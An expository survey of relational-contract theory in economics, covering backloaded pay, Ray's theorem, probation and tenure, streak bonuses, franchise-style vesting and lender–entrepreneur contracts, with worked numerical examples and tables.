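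The difference matters for manufacturing, where some had doubted Vernon's argument. A factory needs new machines and new models more often than a mine does, so the company always has further investment it can withhold. One study of the Mexican car industry even suggested that power had shifted towards the foreign companies, as local businesses came to depend on them and lobbied on their behalf. Thomas and Worrall's result depends on repeated investment, so it applies directly to manufacturing. They conclude that any forces in the company's favour would have to be especially strong to outweigh the tendency for the host's returns to rise.

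The contract also resembles a tax holiday, in which a government exempts a new investor from tax for some years. Other economists had explained tax holidays by the cost of setting up, which locks the investor in, or by a productive country's wish to distinguish itself from less productive ones. Thomas and Worrall's model doesn't require either explanation. Governments usually grant a fixed number of years, but in the model the length of the holiday depends on events. In the example, it ends in the third good year, which could be the company's third year in the country or its twelfth.

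Companies seem to hold back investment on purpose. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that managers in the chemical and petrochemical industries staged their investments more gradually than engineering or cost would justify, so that they would have something new to offer when the authorities pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project at Cold Lake in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme, and later resumed it in six stages. One executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there". These cases fit the model's prediction about investment. They provide less evidence about payments, and a company might instead invest in stages to learn about costs and demand before spending more.

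### When both sides invest

In the foreign-investment model, the host's only contribution is to refrain from expropriation. In Thomas and Worrall's 2018 paper, both parties invest in a joint project, and either can seize part of the output. When both are risk-neutral and neither can have negative consumption, one party may again have to wait for its reward. During the wait, it consumes nothing and invests more than the efficient amount, while the other party receives all the output and invests too little.

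The overinvestment lets a partner who can't pay a deposit contribute extra work instead. At the efficient level, the last unit invested just covers its own cost, so investing slightly more wastes almost nothing. The extra output goes to the other party, which is then willing to promise larger rewards later. The overinvestment shrinks as the relationship matures and disappears once the waiting party begins to receive its share.

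Only one of the two parties has its rewards backloaded in this way, and which one depends on how they initially divide the surplus. Thomas and Worrall credit Ray with the most general result of this type for relationships without uncertainty in which the principal can commit within each period.

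## Ray's theorem: why efficient agreements shift value to the agent

The foreign investor's contract gradually moves in favour of the host, the party with a reason to break it. Ray proves that, under very general conditions, efficient agreements between a principal and an agent also gradually move in favour of the agent. For each period, the two agree on a list of actions and a payment, and each can see afterwards whether the other complied. Only the agent can break the current terms, but the principal can end the relationship before any later period, so the agreement must never leave her expecting a loss from continuing.

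A self-enforcing agreement is efficient if no other one would help one side without hurting the other. Ray's main theorem is that every efficient self-enforcing agreement reaches, after a finite number of periods, the continuation that is best for the agent. Initial bargaining power affects how long this takes but not which continuation the agreement reaches. The theorem assumes that the first best cannot be achieved, since otherwise the agent's temptation to break the agreement might never constrain it.

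### More work today for a promise about tomorrow

In Ray's employment example, a worker who puts in h hours produces h units of output. Let the effort cost him h²/2, and measure hours so that h = 1 is the efficient working day, at which the last bit of work costs him exactly what it produces. Let δ = 0.6, and let a worker who shirks earn 0.2 a period elsewhere from the next period on, which is worth 0.6 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.3 today. The condition for him to work, which again leaves out today's wage, is then

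0.6 × Vₜ₊₁ − 0.3 ≥ hₜ²/2.

Suppose he works half a day, the condition holds with equality, and the employer still expects some profit from the next period on. If she promises him 0.01 more next period, the promise is worth 0.006 to him today, so he will put up with 0.006 more effort, which at h = 0.5 produces about 0.012 more output. The employer gains about 0.012 from a promise that costs her 0.006. She can share the difference by raising today's wage, which leaves both better off without weakening his incentives.

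The original agreement was therefore inefficient. The employer can repeat this step as long as the worker's day is shorter than 1 and she still has future profit to give away. If nothing limits today's pay, an efficient agreement leaves no such gains, so the employer expects no profit from the second period on.

From then on the wage equals output. Setting w = h in every period turns the worker's condition into

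0.6h − h²/2 ≥ 0.12,

and the largest h that satisfies it is 0.6 + √0.12, or about 0.95. Ray calls this the mature phase. The worker puts in 0.95 of an efficient day, earns 0.95 and gains 0.50 after the cost of his effort, which gives him a promised value of 1.25. A full day is not sustainable, because at h = 1 the left-hand side is only 0.10. The lost surplus is tiny, at about 0.3 per cent.

All of the employer's profit has to come from the first period. If a worker who turns the job down also needs a period to find other work, his alternative is worth 0.3. The employer can then ask him to work 0.95 of a day without pay in the first period and give him the mature contract afterwards. This arrangement is worth exactly 0.3 to him, and she keeps all of the first period's output, which is 0.95.

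### When each wage has to cover the effort

A period of unpaid work violates the strict cash constraint because it leaves the worker 0.45 short. If every wage must at least cover the cost of effort, the employer could still switch to the mature contract in the second period, but her profit would be only 0.50. She can earn 0.70 by moving to that contract more slowly.

| Period | Hours | Wage | Worker's net gain | Promised value V | Employer's profit this period | Employer's expected profit P(V) |
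|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 1.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 and later | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |

Because the worker's net gain can't be negative, V can grow by at most about 67 per cent (a factor of 1/0.6) from one period to the next. To offer him 1.25 in the second period, the employer would have to start him at 0.75 or more. She prefers to start him at 0.44 and let V grow at the maximum rate. As V grows, his day gets longer, because a worker with more to lose will put in more effort without shirking. In the third period he needs less than the maximum growth to reach 1.25, and he takes the difference in cash.

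Thomas and Worrall (2010), in *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints*, likewise attribute the delay to the agent's inability to borrow to make a large first payment to the principal.

The employer's profit per period rises from 0.39 to 0.50 before it collapses, even though the total profit she can still expect falls throughout. Ray finds this pattern whenever money is worth the same to both sides, except around the end of the initial phase. Total surplus rises as the worker's day gets longer, and the employer keeps the increase as long as he is paid only enough to cover the cost of his effort.

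The worker also wants shorter hours at first and longer hours later. If he could choose his hours at his current hourly pay, he would set h equal to that pay. In the first period he earns 0.26 per unit of work and would choose 0.26, but the employer asks for twice that. In the mature phase he earns 1 per unit and would choose a full day, but she allows only 0.95. Lazear's senior worker also wants longer hours, because he earns more than he produces. In Ray's model the mature worker earns exactly what he produces, and the employer limits his hours because a longer day would tempt him to shirk.

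Ray suggests that overwork may be more common where unemployment is high, since employers with more bargaining power can impose a longer initial phase. The model also predicts that senior employees work longer hours yet feel underworked, which he regards as an open empirical question. There is a parallel in lending, where a new borrower has to take a larger loan than he would choose at his effective interest rate, and an established borrower gets a still larger loan but would like to borrow even more.

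### A worker who needs the money now

These calculations treat a unit of money as equally valuable in every period. For a poor, risk-averse worker, as for a risk-averse host country, the harm from waiting for payment could outweigh the benefit of better incentives.

Ray proves this case by contradiction, using dates far in the future. Suppose the principal expected future profit at every date, forever. Define the exchange ratio at each date as what one more unit of money is worth to the agent, divided by what it costs the principal. If this ratio were higher at a later date than at an earlier one, the principal could move pay to the later date and make both sides better off. In an efficient agreement, the ratio therefore never rises, at least between dates when the agent's pay is above its minimum.

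A positive ratio that never rises must converge. Once it is nearly constant, moving pay to a later date costs almost nothing but still strengthens the agent's incentives in the meantime by a definite amount. The principal could use this to improve the agreement, so the agreement wasn't efficient. Her expected profit must therefore reach zero at some date, and an efficient agreement that leaves her nothing gives the agent as much as he can get.

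Ray also requires that an extra unit of pay not help an agent who defaults more than it helps one who complies. In the employment example it helps both equally, since a shirker keeps his wage. Ray expects his results to fail in general without this condition. The agent's best continuation may be a repeating cycle of terms, and Ray can show that the terms are constant only when money is worth the same to both sides at all times.

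### When there is nothing to postpone

If the worker has all the bargaining power at the start, he gets the mature contract from the first period and his terms never change, because the employer has no future profit from which to promise him more.

In Lazear's model, employers defer pay even though competition gives workers the whole surplus, but those employers have committed to bearing a loss on older workers. Ray's employer would leave as soon as she expected to lose money. Ray also points out that the worker in his model cannot borrow against future earnings, so the worker can't pay the employer up front. Under these conditions, an agreement that gives the worker the whole surplus leaves no room to defer pay.

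Patience can also make deferral unnecessary. In the example, a full day becomes sustainable once δ reaches 0.625. At δ = 0.7, the worker will put in a full day at any constant wage between 0.91 and 1, so two workers with different bargaining power can earn different wages forever. An employer with enough bargaining power to push the worker's terms below that range would still have to improve them over time, but only until the full day became sustainable. If the first best may be sustainable, Ray's conclusion is therefore weaker, namely that every efficient agreement eventually becomes either fully efficient or the best one for the agent.

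When the first best cannot be achieved, all mature contracts look the same, regardless of who had more bargaining power at the start. An economist who wants to measure bargaining power therefore needs data from the early years of a relationship.

### The employer's temptation to start again

By the third period in the table, the employer expects only 0.04 more from her current worker but would expect 0.70 from a new one. She would like to dismiss him just before his large raise. Ray observes that if she could replace workers at no cost and without anyone noticing, only constant agreements would survive, because workers would not believe they would get the raise.

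The employer's best constant contract requires 0.6 of a day's work at a wage of 0.50. It earns her 0.10 a period, worth 0.25 in total. Her freedom to replace workers therefore reduces her profit by almost two-thirds.

If replacing a worker is costly, the employer can credibly defer some of his reward. Suppose finding and training a new worker costs her 0.53. The current worker's terms can then improve until he works 0.82 of a day for a wage of 0.76. At that point the employer still earns 0.06 a period, which has a present value of 0.15, the same as she would have left after replacing him. If his terms were any better, she would dismiss him. Her expected profit at the start is 0.68, nearly as much as if she could never replace a worker.

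Reputation can serve the same purpose without a court if future workers know how she treated earlier ones and refuse to trust her after an unjustified dismissal. When they see only that a worker has left, they can't tell whether he shirked or she broke the agreement. Ray conjectures that terms would still shift in the agent's favour in such cases, though perhaps not all the way.

*Relational Contracts, Limited Liability, and Employment Dynamics* (Fong and Li, 2009) describes how Henry Ford paid five dollars a day, about twice the market wage, to workers who had completed six months' probation. Some workers had this worry, fearing that Ford would systematically fire people before the six months were up. Fong and Li quote two other economists' speculation that this fear kept Ford from making the probation longer.

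Even an employer who keeps her workers may want to renegotiate their terms. Ray's agreements are already efficient, so they survive the usual kind of renegotiation, in which both sides must gain. But if the employer could use her original bargaining power again every period, she would reset the worker to his starting terms each time, and value would never shift towards him.

Workers also need some idea of how much the employer has to lose. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) considers a principal who alone knows how good her outside option is. It finds that if she has the bargaining power, she wants to understate that option. The agent then trusts her promises and works hard, and she breaks them. Yang (2013) studies a more favourable case, in which firms can't commit and workers differ in ways that only they know. Workers who have stayed longer are more likely to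 be good, so the firm expects more from them than from a new recruit and can raise their wages without wanting to replace them.

Backloading can make a market more robust when defaulters are hard to trace. Ray considers agents who can leave after a default and find a new principal who knows nothing of their past. If principals have most of the bargaining power, a defaulter has to start over with several periods of poor terms. He has little to lose when agents have all the bargaining power, because he gets the best terms again immediately. Ray suggests that when economic development makes people more mobile and sanctions weaker, the markets most likely to survive are those in which principals have strong bargaining power.

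### When both sides can cheat

Ray's employer must at least pay the current wage. In Thomas and Worrall's joint projects, however, postponing one partner's reward has a drawback, because the other partner may later seize output instead of paying it.

Some backloading survives. Once the partner who had to wait receives his share, the agreement settles on the terms that maximise joint surplus among those that both partners will keep. In Ray's employment example, these are also the best terms for the worker. When both partners can cheat, the terms lie between the best for one partner and the best for the other.

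Thomas and Worrall illustrate this with two partners who discount at δ = 1/3. Each can seize everything the other has produced, but loses his own output by doing so. The efficient investments are 0.33 for the first partner and 1 for the second, which would yield a surplus of 1.33 a period. The partners eventually invest only 0.15 and 0.44, for a surplus of 1.19, and both are then just willing to continue. The second partner could safely invest more only if the first received a larger share, but the second would cheat if his own share were reduced. The partners can sustain efficient investment once δ reaches 1/2.

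Thomas and Worrall show that private savings make no difference as long as the interest rate is no higher than the rate at which the partners discount the future. The partner who takes all the early output could save some of it to pay the other later, but he can keep those savings if he breaks the agreement. The partner who is waiting has nothing to save. Money in escrow could change the result, because it would serve as a deposit that a trusted third party would withhold from a partner who cheated.

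### Bonuses, wage floors and tenure

Many self-enforcing agreements never change their terms. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989) shows that an employment agreement no court can enforce requires a strictly positive surplus, and that the agreement's form depends on how the two sides divide that surplus. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) shows that the best agreement can often be stationary, with the same terms in every period, even when effort is hidden.

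This is because money can do everything a changing contract would do. The earlier agent works for a bonus of 2.5 per success, and each success is worth 6 to the principal. If he also pays her 1 at the start of each period, he just breaks even and she keeps the entire surplus of 3.8. An immediate bonus motivates him just as well as the promise of better terms later. She will pay the bonus voluntarily if it is less than the future surplus she would lose by breaking her word, which requires δ to be at least about 0.4.

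With a wage floor, the agent can no longer make the payment of 1. He keeps that amount as rent in every period, and the principal has a reason to make later terms depend on earlier results. Fong and Li add such a floor to a simple version of Levin's model. If the surplus is large and the floor is high enough, the job starts with a probation in which the agent earns the minimum wage whatever his results. The probation ends in dismissal or tenure, which is a permanent job with a bonus for each success.

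Let the floor be zero and δ = 0.9. A tenured agent earns a rent of 1 in every period, so tenure is worth 10 to him. A new agent starts with a promised value of 5. To make him work, a success must raise his discounted prospects by 2.5 relative to a failure, so his promised value rises to 7.2 after a success and falls to 4.4 after a failure. Three successes in a row raise it past 10, and he gets tenure. Six straight failures lower it to 0.6, which is less than the 1 needed to keep him working, and he faces a lottery between dismissal and another chance.

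The agent receives no bonus during probation because job security is a cheaper reward for the principal. Fong and Li explain that a bonus only divides the surplus between the two sides, whereas a more secure job also makes them more likely to keep producing it. The principal therefore rewards early successes with security and pays cash only once the agent's job can't become any more secure. As a result, pay depends more on performance after tenure than before it.

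The principal could offer tenure on the first day and never lose a willing worker, but she can earn more by promising the agent slightly less. If she started him at a promised value of 9.9 instead of 10, she would save 0.1, and he would have to fail at least 43 times before his job was in danger. The first small cut therefore reduces the surplus by almost nothing. She keeps lowering his starting value until a further cut would lose her as much through premature dismissals as it would save.

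Tenure also requires the agent to trust the principal to pay the bonuses. When the surplus is small, a bonus large enough to motivate the agent would cost the principal more than the relationship is worth to her, so she must keep using the threat of dismissal. In the published version of the paper, *Relational contracts, limited liability, and employment dynamics*, Fong and Li (2017) compare this with what she could achieve by committing to a long-term contract. Without commitment, relationships are less likely to survive, and those that do are less efficient. They can also cycle among phases, whereas relationships under the best long-term contract always reach a steady state.

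### One rent for each relationship

Backloading lets the principal use the same rent many times, which gives her a reason to stay with her existing agents. Simon Board's *Relational Contracts and the Value of Loyalty* (2011) develops this argument. Thomas and Worrall describe an early version of his model, in which the principal has several possible trading partners but can trade with only one each period.

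Suppose a buyer has to advance 10 to a supplier, who could disappear with the money. Whenever he holds the advance, honouring the agreement must be worth at least 10 to him. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a supplier who works for the buyer in every period needs a profit of 1 each time, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If he works only every second period, he needs 1.9 each time, which again has a present value of 10. The present value of the supplier's rent is the same however often they trade, so the buyer effectively pays it once, when the relationship begins.

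The buyer would have to leave a second supplier a rent too. If a newcomer offers to do one job for 3 less than the established supplier, she should refuse, because she would have to leave him a rent of 10 to save 3. She should hire him only if he is likely to stay cheaper for long enough to cover the cost of making him trustworthy. Akerlof and Katz's employer spreads the fixed cost of a trust fund over a long career for a similar reason.

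## Private costs: when the agent knows something the principal does not

The buyer in Board's model knows what each job costs her supplier. But a ride-hailing platform can see only whether a driver accepts a ride, not how tired he is or what else he could be doing. If it offers the average cost of a ride, drivers with a higher cost that day refuse. If it offers enough to persuade everyone, most drivers earn more than they needed to accept. Economists call what an agent gains from privately knowing his own cost an information rent.

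Liu shows how a deposit removes the problem when costs are independent over time. Suppose a day's work costs the agent anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. Before he learns the cost, he gives the principal a deposit of 100. If he works, the principal returns the deposit and pays him 5. He accepts because 5 covers his cost on average. Even if the cost is 10, he works, since refusing would save him 10 but lose him the 5 in pay and the deposit. This is the first best as long as the work is always worth more than it costs. The principal can do the same every day, because neither side can learn anything about tomorrow's cost from today's.

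### Holding back the first wage

Now suppose the agent has no deposit. His cost is between 0 and 1, again with every value equally likely, and a period's work is worth 1.2 to the principal. In a single period, an agent offered a wage of w works with probability w, so the principal's expected profit is w(1.2 − w). She does best with a wage of 0.6, which earns her 0.36. Over two separate periods she earns 0.72, whereas with deposits she would earn 1.4.

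With two periods, the principal can hold back the first wage of 0.6 and promise to add 0.5 to it if the agent also works in the second period. An agent who has worked in the first period then gets 1.1 if he works in the second and nothing otherwise. His cost is never more than 1, so he always works in the second period. She pays only 0.5 for that period's work, which is the agent's average cost.

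A payment of 1.1 is too low if an agent who sits out the first period can still earn 0.6 in the second. That chance is worth 0.18 to him before he knows his second-period cost, so he would start in the first period only if his cost in that period were below 0.42. To make him start at any cost up to 0.6, the principal has to pay 1.28 for the two periods, which leaves her a profit of 0.82.

The principal can do better still by making an early start more attractive and a late start less attractive. The best contract without lotteries pays 1.38 for working in both periods and only 0.13 for working in the second alone. About 87 per cent of agents start at once, and she earns 0.91.

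### Why streaks pay

Liu works out a three-period example in which costs lie between 1 and 2 and work is worth 2 to the principal. The best contract offers three payments, all made at the end. These payments determine the highest cost at which the agent will start.

| The agent works in | Total pay | Starts if his cost that period is at most | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods 1, 2 and 3 | 4.82 | 1.78 | 78% |
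| Periods 2 and 3 | 2.76 | 1.25 | 6% |
| Period 3 only | 1.14 | 1.14 | 2% |
| No period, or any other pattern | 0 | – | 14% |

An agent who works in the first and third periods but not the second gets nothing. The principal expects a profit of 1.01, compared with 0.75 if she offers the best single-period wage, 1.5, in each of the three periods.

Reward schemes of this kind are common. Uber pays bonuses for consecutive trips, and the language app Duolingo rewards lessons on consecutive days. Liu's model offers a reason for streaks that doesn't depend on habit or the wish to keep drivers away from a competitor. A day's work in the model is worth the same whatever happened the day before, but streaks are useful because the pay held back from the first day of work can discipline the agent on every later day. Since the principal pays the average cost of those later days, requiring them makes an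 early start neither more nor less attractive, and so costs her nothing elsewhere in the menu.

The principal makes poor late offers because generous ones would encourage agents to wait, and it would then have to pay early starters more. Some agents therefore never start, even though their work would always have been worth more than it cost.

Liu proves that the best contract has this form if the lowest possible cost plus the average cost is at least as large as the highest possible cost. The pay held back for starting is always more than the lowest cost, so under this condition that pay plus the average cost is enough to make the agent work even when his cost is highest. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Costs between 0 and 1 violate it, yet the two-period contract still works because the principal holds back much more than the minimum. The theorem also assumes that work is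 always efficient, that costs are independent over time, that the principal can commit, and that she uses no lotteries.

Under the same condition, the principal drops the late offers if work is valuable enough to her. She then pays the agent the highest possible cost for one period and the average cost for each of the others, and he always works. In the two-period example, she switches to this simple contract once work is worth 1.25. In the three-period example, the simple contract would pay the agent 5 and earn her 1.00, so the elaborate menu earns her less than 0.01 more. The agent gets a single rent of 0.5 however long the simple contract lasts, much as Board's buyer pays one rent per supplier. Over 30 periods, the simple contract would earn the principal 14.5 out of a possible 15.

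If the condition fails badly, withholding one day's pay may not be enough to motivate the agent. Suppose work usually costs him about 1 but occasionally costs 10. The threat of losing one ordinary day's pay would not make him come in on a day that costs 10, so the principal may need to withhold several days' pay first. Liu shows that without any condition on the distribution of costs, the best contract has two stages. In the first, the agent works only when his cost is low, and his unpaid earnings accumulate. In the second, he works every day until the end. Liu compares the stages to a trial period and a permanent job.

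Only the pay from the first stage has to be deferred. In the three-period menu, an agent who starts immediately could receive 1.5 after the second period, and 1.5 plus the remaining 1.82 after the third.

Lotteries can improve on the menu. An agent who starts work has more pay at stake than is needed to keep him working, while one who sits out has none. The principal can correct this by occasionally excusing, at random, an agent whose cost is fairly high and promising him a large sum if he works in all the remaining periods. Agents with lower costs then gain less by exaggerating their costs, because they profit from doing so only when they work. But the agent cannot check that the principal has run the lottery honestly, so Liu concentrates on contracts without one.

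### A shop that its manager can earn

In the three-period menu, an agent may bear costs of 1.7 and 2 before being paid, which the strict cash constraint rules out. Krishna and Taylor impose that constraint in a model where only the manager sees the production cost each period. The firm has no fixed end date, and the principal chooses how much the manager produces.

Suppose a shop earns 4√q from q units, and the unit cost is 1 or 2 with equal probability each period. The efficient output is 4 units when the cost is 1 and 1 unit when it is 2. With efficient output and δ = 0.9, the shop is worth 30.

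The manager is tempted to report a cost of 2 when it is really 1. The principal would then reimburse him 2 for each unit, and he would pocket half of it. If she orders q units after a high-cost report, the lie gains him q. A low-cost report must therefore be worth q more to him than a high-cost one. Early in the relationship, the principal provides this difference entirely through promises. If V_low and V_high are his promised values after the two reports, then

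δV_low = V + q/2 and δV_high = V − q/2.

For example, if V is 3 and she orders 0.8 units at the high cost, V rises to 3.78 after a low-cost report and falls to 2.89 after a high-cost one.

V can't fall below zero, so q can't exceed 2V. If V is 0.2, the principal can order at most 0.4 units at the high cost, although 1 unit would be efficient. After a low-cost report, the principal always orders the efficient amount, 4 units, because no manager gains by claiming a cost lower than his own.

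As V grows, the principal can order more at the high cost, until V reaches

V* = (expected information rent per period at efficient output)/(1 − δ).

In the example, the manager gains 1 in half of all periods, so V* is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Once V reaches 5, it stays there, and output is always efficient. The manager receives 1 in cash after every low-cost report. Krishna and Taylor call him a vested partner. In the version they published in 2013 with Giuseppe Lopomo, payments likewise begin only when the agent effectively becomes the owner.

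Because the shop manager's costs are private, his promised value V must sometimes fall. Otherwise he could report high costs without losing anything. In Thomas and Worrall's foreign-investment model, by contrast, the host's promised value never falls. The cost to the principal of promising the manager one more unit, −P′(V), rises after a report of the lowest cost and falls after a report of the highest, but on average stays the same from one period to the next. V can settle only at V*, because at any lower value the next report moves it again. A manager who stays long enough therefore becomes a partner with probability 1.

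The agent may not stay that long. If the principal can replace him, she dismisses him once V falls far enough, pays him V as severance, and hires someone else. The order of low-cost and high-cost periods also matters. A run of low-cost periods at the start makes him a permanent partner, but the same run may come too late if it follows many high-cost periods.

A manager with 5 in savings could pay it in and become a partner immediately, although the shop is worth 30. The principal can also keep withholding cash after V reaches 5. V then rises after every report, and once it reaches 30, she owes the manager everything the shop will ever earn and can settle the debt by giving him the shop.

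Krishna and Taylor compare this contract with franchise schemes for managers who lack capital. The sandwich chain Quiznos financed all but 5,000 dollars of an operator's investment. The operator drew a salary, and 80 per cent of profits went to paying off the company's share, which an executive expected to take two to five years. The company covered first-year losses but added them to the debt, and after 12 months it could consider replacing an operator whose restaurant made no profit. Bad periods therefore delayed ownership, as in the model. However, this account comes from the company and doesn't show how many operators became owners. In 1982, McDonald's charged a franchise fee of 125,000 dollars for restaurants whose profits over the contract had an estimated present value of 300,000 to 450,000 dollars. Krishna and Taylor cite the suggestion that franchisees' lack of capital partly explains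 why the fee was so much lower than the profits.

### Bad luck that lasts

Krasikov and Lamba (2021), in *A theory of dynamic contracting with financial constraints*, study an agent with no spare cash whose private information persists. For example, a shop in a declining street will probably have high costs next year too. Each successive bad shock moves the contract further from efficiency, and each good shock brings it closer. How many good shocks the agent needs before the principal gives him any cash depends on how the relationship has gone so far. Eventually the contract becomes efficient.

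The contract becomes efficient with probability 1, as in Krishna and Taylor's model, but takes longer on average when shocks are more persistent. Krasikov and Lamba conclude that models with independent shocks make financial constraints disappear too quickly. The vested manager's 5 may therefore be a poor guide to how soon a real franchisee could expect to become a partner. An earlier version, *A Theory of Dynamic Contracting with Financial Constraints* (Lamba and Krasikov, 2017), divides the loss of efficiency into the effects of backloading and of the agent's shortage of cash. It also finds that once a contract becomes efficient, it stays efficient. This can fail if the principal is more patient than the agent. *Implications of unequal discounting in dynamic contracting* (Krasikov, Lamba and Mettral, 2020) finds lasting cyclical distortions in that case.

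### A lie that bankrupts the liar

Krähmer and Strausz object to how earlier papers, including Krishna and Taylor's, treat an agent who lies. Krähmer and Strausz use an example with two periods, no discounting and a buyer who values one unit per period at 1. The seller's cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The best contract pays the seller exactly his reported cost in the first period and rewards a low report with a higher price in the second.

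| Reported first-period cost | First payment | Value of the second period to the seller | Second-period price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Above 0.61 | 0, no production | 0.06 | 0.33 |

A seller with a cost of 0.1 who reports 0.4 makes 0.3 in the first period but loses 0.3 of future value, so he gains nothing by exaggerating his cost. The buyer is willing to offer the sellers with the lowest costs a second-period price above 1, the good's value to her, because the prospect of that price discourages them from overstating their costs in the first period.

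A seller may also lie in the opposite direction, by understating his cost. If his cost is 0.4 and he reports 0.1, he gains 0.3 of future value but is 0.3 short in the first period. In the earlier papers, this shortfall is a loss that cancels his gain. Krähmer and Strausz point out that a seller without cash would instead have to break the contract. Everyone would see the breach, and the buyer could end the relationship. She therefore doesn't have to offer any further incentive to stop sellers from understating their costs. The exception is a report so high that it leads to no production, because the seller then has no production costs to cover.

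Krähmer and Strausz show that the buyer's best contract stays the same even though she has fewer lies to deter. She could use the extra freedom to make future value fall more steeply as reported cost rises, but giving some sellers very good prospects and others very poor ones is expensive for her. Sellers with poor prospects would get such a low second-period price that they often wouldn't produce, and she would pay those with very good prospects more without getting much more output. So she makes future value fall by just enough to prevent sellers from exaggerating their costs. At that slope, sellers wouldn't gain from understating costs even by the older papers' calculations.

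The objection therefore corrects the reasoning behind Krishna and Taylor's contract but does not overturn the contract itself. The earlier version, *Dynamic Screening with Verifiable Bankruptcy* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2022), gives an example in which the best contract may change because the seller's private information also affects what the good is worth to the buyer, as when high costs go with high quality. Krähmer and Strausz also acknowledge that real liquidity problems can be partly chosen and can lead to restructuring, so a court may struggle to tell whether a seller was really unable to pay.

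Their example also makes it possible to compare the different cash constraints using the same costs.

| What the contract can impose on the seller | Buyer's profit over two periods |
|---|---|
| Nothing lasting: a separate price of 0.5 each period | 0.50 |
| No loss in any period | 0.57 |
| No negative payments (Liu's constraint, without lotteries) | 0.60 |
| Any loss, but he knows his first cost when he signs | 0.75 |
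| Any loss, and he signs before he knows it | 1.00 |

Under the strict constraint, backloading recovers only 0.07 of the 0.50 that the buyer loses by offering separate prices instead of the first-best contract. Most of this gain comes from additional trade, since the seller's payoff falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. Relaxing the constraint to Liu's version adds just 0.03 to the buyer's gain, so in this example a seller's inability to cover a temporary loss matters much less than the ban on charging him.

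### Taking the money and leaving

A large penalty for breach may be unenforceable even against a seller with plenty of money, because courts routinely strike down agreed damages that look excessive compared with the buyer's loss. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015), in *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, study a long trading relationship in which damages are limited in this way. The seller's cost is either low or high, never changes, and is known only to him.

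Suppose a year's work on a tunnel costs a low-cost contractor 6 and a high-cost one 10, and the project lasts four years. The client offers a high-cost contractor three-quarters of the work each year for 7.5, which just covers his cost. A low-cost contractor could accept this offer and make a profit of 3 a year. To get him to reveal his low cost and do all the work, the client must therefore let him make a profit of 12 over the four years.

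She could pay him 18 in the first year and 6 in each of the others. A high-cost contractor who pretended to have low costs would then gain 8 in the first year and lose 4 in each of the next three, so he would be honest if he had to finish. But if he can leave after a year and pay damages of less than 8, he will pretend to have low costs and leave after the first year. If she instead paid 6, 6, 6 and 18, he would lose 12 before the large payment arrived, and a low-cost contractor would still earn 12.

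In Martimort and colleagues' model, the seller can also take an advance payment and then deliver poor quality. Larger orders make this more tempting, so the buyer limits early orders as well as early payments. Prices and volumes both rise during the first phase of the contract. A high-cost seller finds it less attractive to pretend to have low costs as time passes, because it would have to keep up the pretence for longer. The contract eventually reaches a mature phase with constant terms.

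In this model, the early restrictions fall on the low-cost seller, whereas Krishna and Taylor's manager always produces the efficient amount when his cost is lowest. The low-cost seller's output becomes efficient in the mature phase. The high-cost seller's output stays below the level the buyer would choose if enforcement were perfect, and the shortfall is larger when enforcement is weaker.

Martimort and colleagues apply the model to construction, where contracts often backload payment but contractors usually press for most of the money early. Contractors have a legitimate reason to want an advance, since they must hire subcontractors and buy equipment before they can start. Clients who agree to an advance often ask for a bond that protects them if the contractor defaults. Critics of the original Channel Tunnel contract objected that it paid too much too early.

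## Noisy results: lenders, entrepreneurs and the threat of closure

A client can see whether her contractor has dug the tunnel, but a lender to a young firm may know only what the entrepreneur tells her. If he reports a bad year, she can't tell whether customers stayed away or he pocketed the takings. If she closed every firm at its first bad report, she would close many sound firms that had merely been unlucky. In the long contracts in this section, bad results lower the promised value V, and the lender closes the firm only when V has almost run out.

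### When the lender cannot see the takings

Clementi and Hopenhayn (2006), in *A Theory of Financing Constraints and Firm Dynamics*, study a lender who pays to set up an entrepreneur's firm and then advances working capital (money for materials and wages) each period. The firm succeeds with probability p and earns y, which is larger if the lender has advanced more. Otherwise it earns nothing. Only the entrepreneur sees whether the firm succeeded. Both sides are risk-neutral, discount at δ and commit to the contract, and the entrepreneur can never pay more than the firm has just earned.

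At first the lender takes all of y after a success, so the entrepreneur's only reward is a higher promised value. He hands the money over if

δV_good ≥ y + δV_bad,

where V_good and V_bad are his promised values after the two reports. The lender makes the gap no wider than this requires. Since she must also deliver V on average,

V_good = [V + (1 − p)y]/δ and V_bad = (V − py)/δ.

In Thomas and Worrall's foreign-investment project, an investment of k yields 4√k in a good year and nothing in an equally likely bad one. Suppose δ is again 7/8, V is 7 and the lender advances 0.77. A good year brings in 3.5 and raises V to 10, while a bad year lowers it to 6. The gap of 4 is worth 3.5 today, which equals what the entrepreneur could have pocketed. If the lender advanced more, she would have to widen the gap, and a bad year would then bring the firm closer to closure. She therefore lends less than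 the efficient amount of 1.

The entrepreneur takes no dividends until V reaches 16. At the efficient investment, a good year brings in 4, so V_bad = (V − 2)/δ, and a bad year lowers V unless V is already at least 16. Of that 16, the firm is worth 8, and the other 8 is a balance the entrepreneur has built up with the lender. Each year the lender takes 1 from the balance to fund the investment, and interest turns the remaining 7 back into 8. Once V reaches 16, the entrepreneur can keep everything the firm earns, and no run of bad years can close it.

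With equal discount rates, postponing dividends until then costs nothing, and it moves V away from closure.

At the other end, V_bad can't be negative, so py can't exceed V. An entrepreneur who is owed very little can get only a tiny loan, and the lender may do better to sell the equipment. Clementi and Hopenhayn find that she should decide by lottery. For example, if the lowest workable V were 2 and V had fallen to 0.5, she would continue with probability 1/4 at a V of 2, and otherwise close the firm and pay him nothing. She closes it because entrepreneurs would hide good results if bad ones had no consequences, not because she has learned that he is a bad manager. He has reported honestly, and the firm's chances next year are as good as ever.

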